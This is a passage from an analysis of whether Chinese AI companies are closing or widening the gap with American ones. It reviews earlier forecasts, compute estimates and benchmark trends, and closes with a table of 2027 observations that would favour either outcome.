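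Later estimates mostly support the lower half of Lin's range. Pilz and Khan estimate that the average leading American AI company has about four times as much compute as ByteDance and nearly 40 times as much as DeepSeek. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July, which supports Lin's point about customers.

In January, Tang thought the gap might be widening because American companies had many models they hadn't released. About six weeks later, Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview. Tang was right about unreleased models, although no benchmark or other public information in January showed how strong this one would be. But his own company's GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits about four months after Anthropic announced the first model that could.

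Yao was more hopeful. He argued that a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years, as had happened in electric cars, but that China would need better chips, more business customers and more willingness to take risks in research. A Chinese model came first on a few tests in 2026, but no Chinese company led overall, and there is little sign yet of a Chinese laboratory setting the direction for everyone else.

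None of this shows whether the forecasts, which run to between January 2029 and January 2031, are right. Lin's was about whether Chinese companies would overtake their American rivals, so both Lin and Kai-Fu Lee would be right if the Chinese companies remained six months behind until 2031. But if the AI Futures Project's dates are roughly correct, the most important part of the race will be over before the period Lin was asked about ends.

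### What to look for in 2027

The clearest early test is when a Chinese model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at about 161 points on Epoch's index. The trend for Chinese models as a group pointed to March 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, while the trends for Moonshot and Zhipu pointed to the end of December 2026. Because the target score is an estimate, a difference of a few weeks would mean little.

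| Observation in 2027 | Would favour a widening gap | Would favour a closing gap |
|---|---|---|
| First Chinese model at Mythos Preview's level | After June | Before March |
| Gap in scores on the same private tests, repeated through the year | Grows | Shrinks |
| Assessments like METR's at several companies | Large speed-ups only in America | Similar speed-ups in China |
| Time between internal use and release of American models | Gets longer while the public lag stays the same | Gets shorter while the public lag stays the same |
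| Late Chinese models, such as GLM-5.5 | More delays, small improvements | Early release, large improvements |
| American limits on research compute | None, or China adopts them too | Binding limits that China doesn't match |

The gap in scores and the lag in months are most useful together. If the American pace stays at twice its old rate and the Chinese pace doesn't change, the lag should grow by about six months over the year. If it grows by only a month or two, Chinese companies have probably sped up as well.

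The gap may become harder to measure just as measuring it becomes more important. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's tests of public models suggest the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Without new tasks that the best American models still often fail, test scores may not show an American lead even if it is growing.
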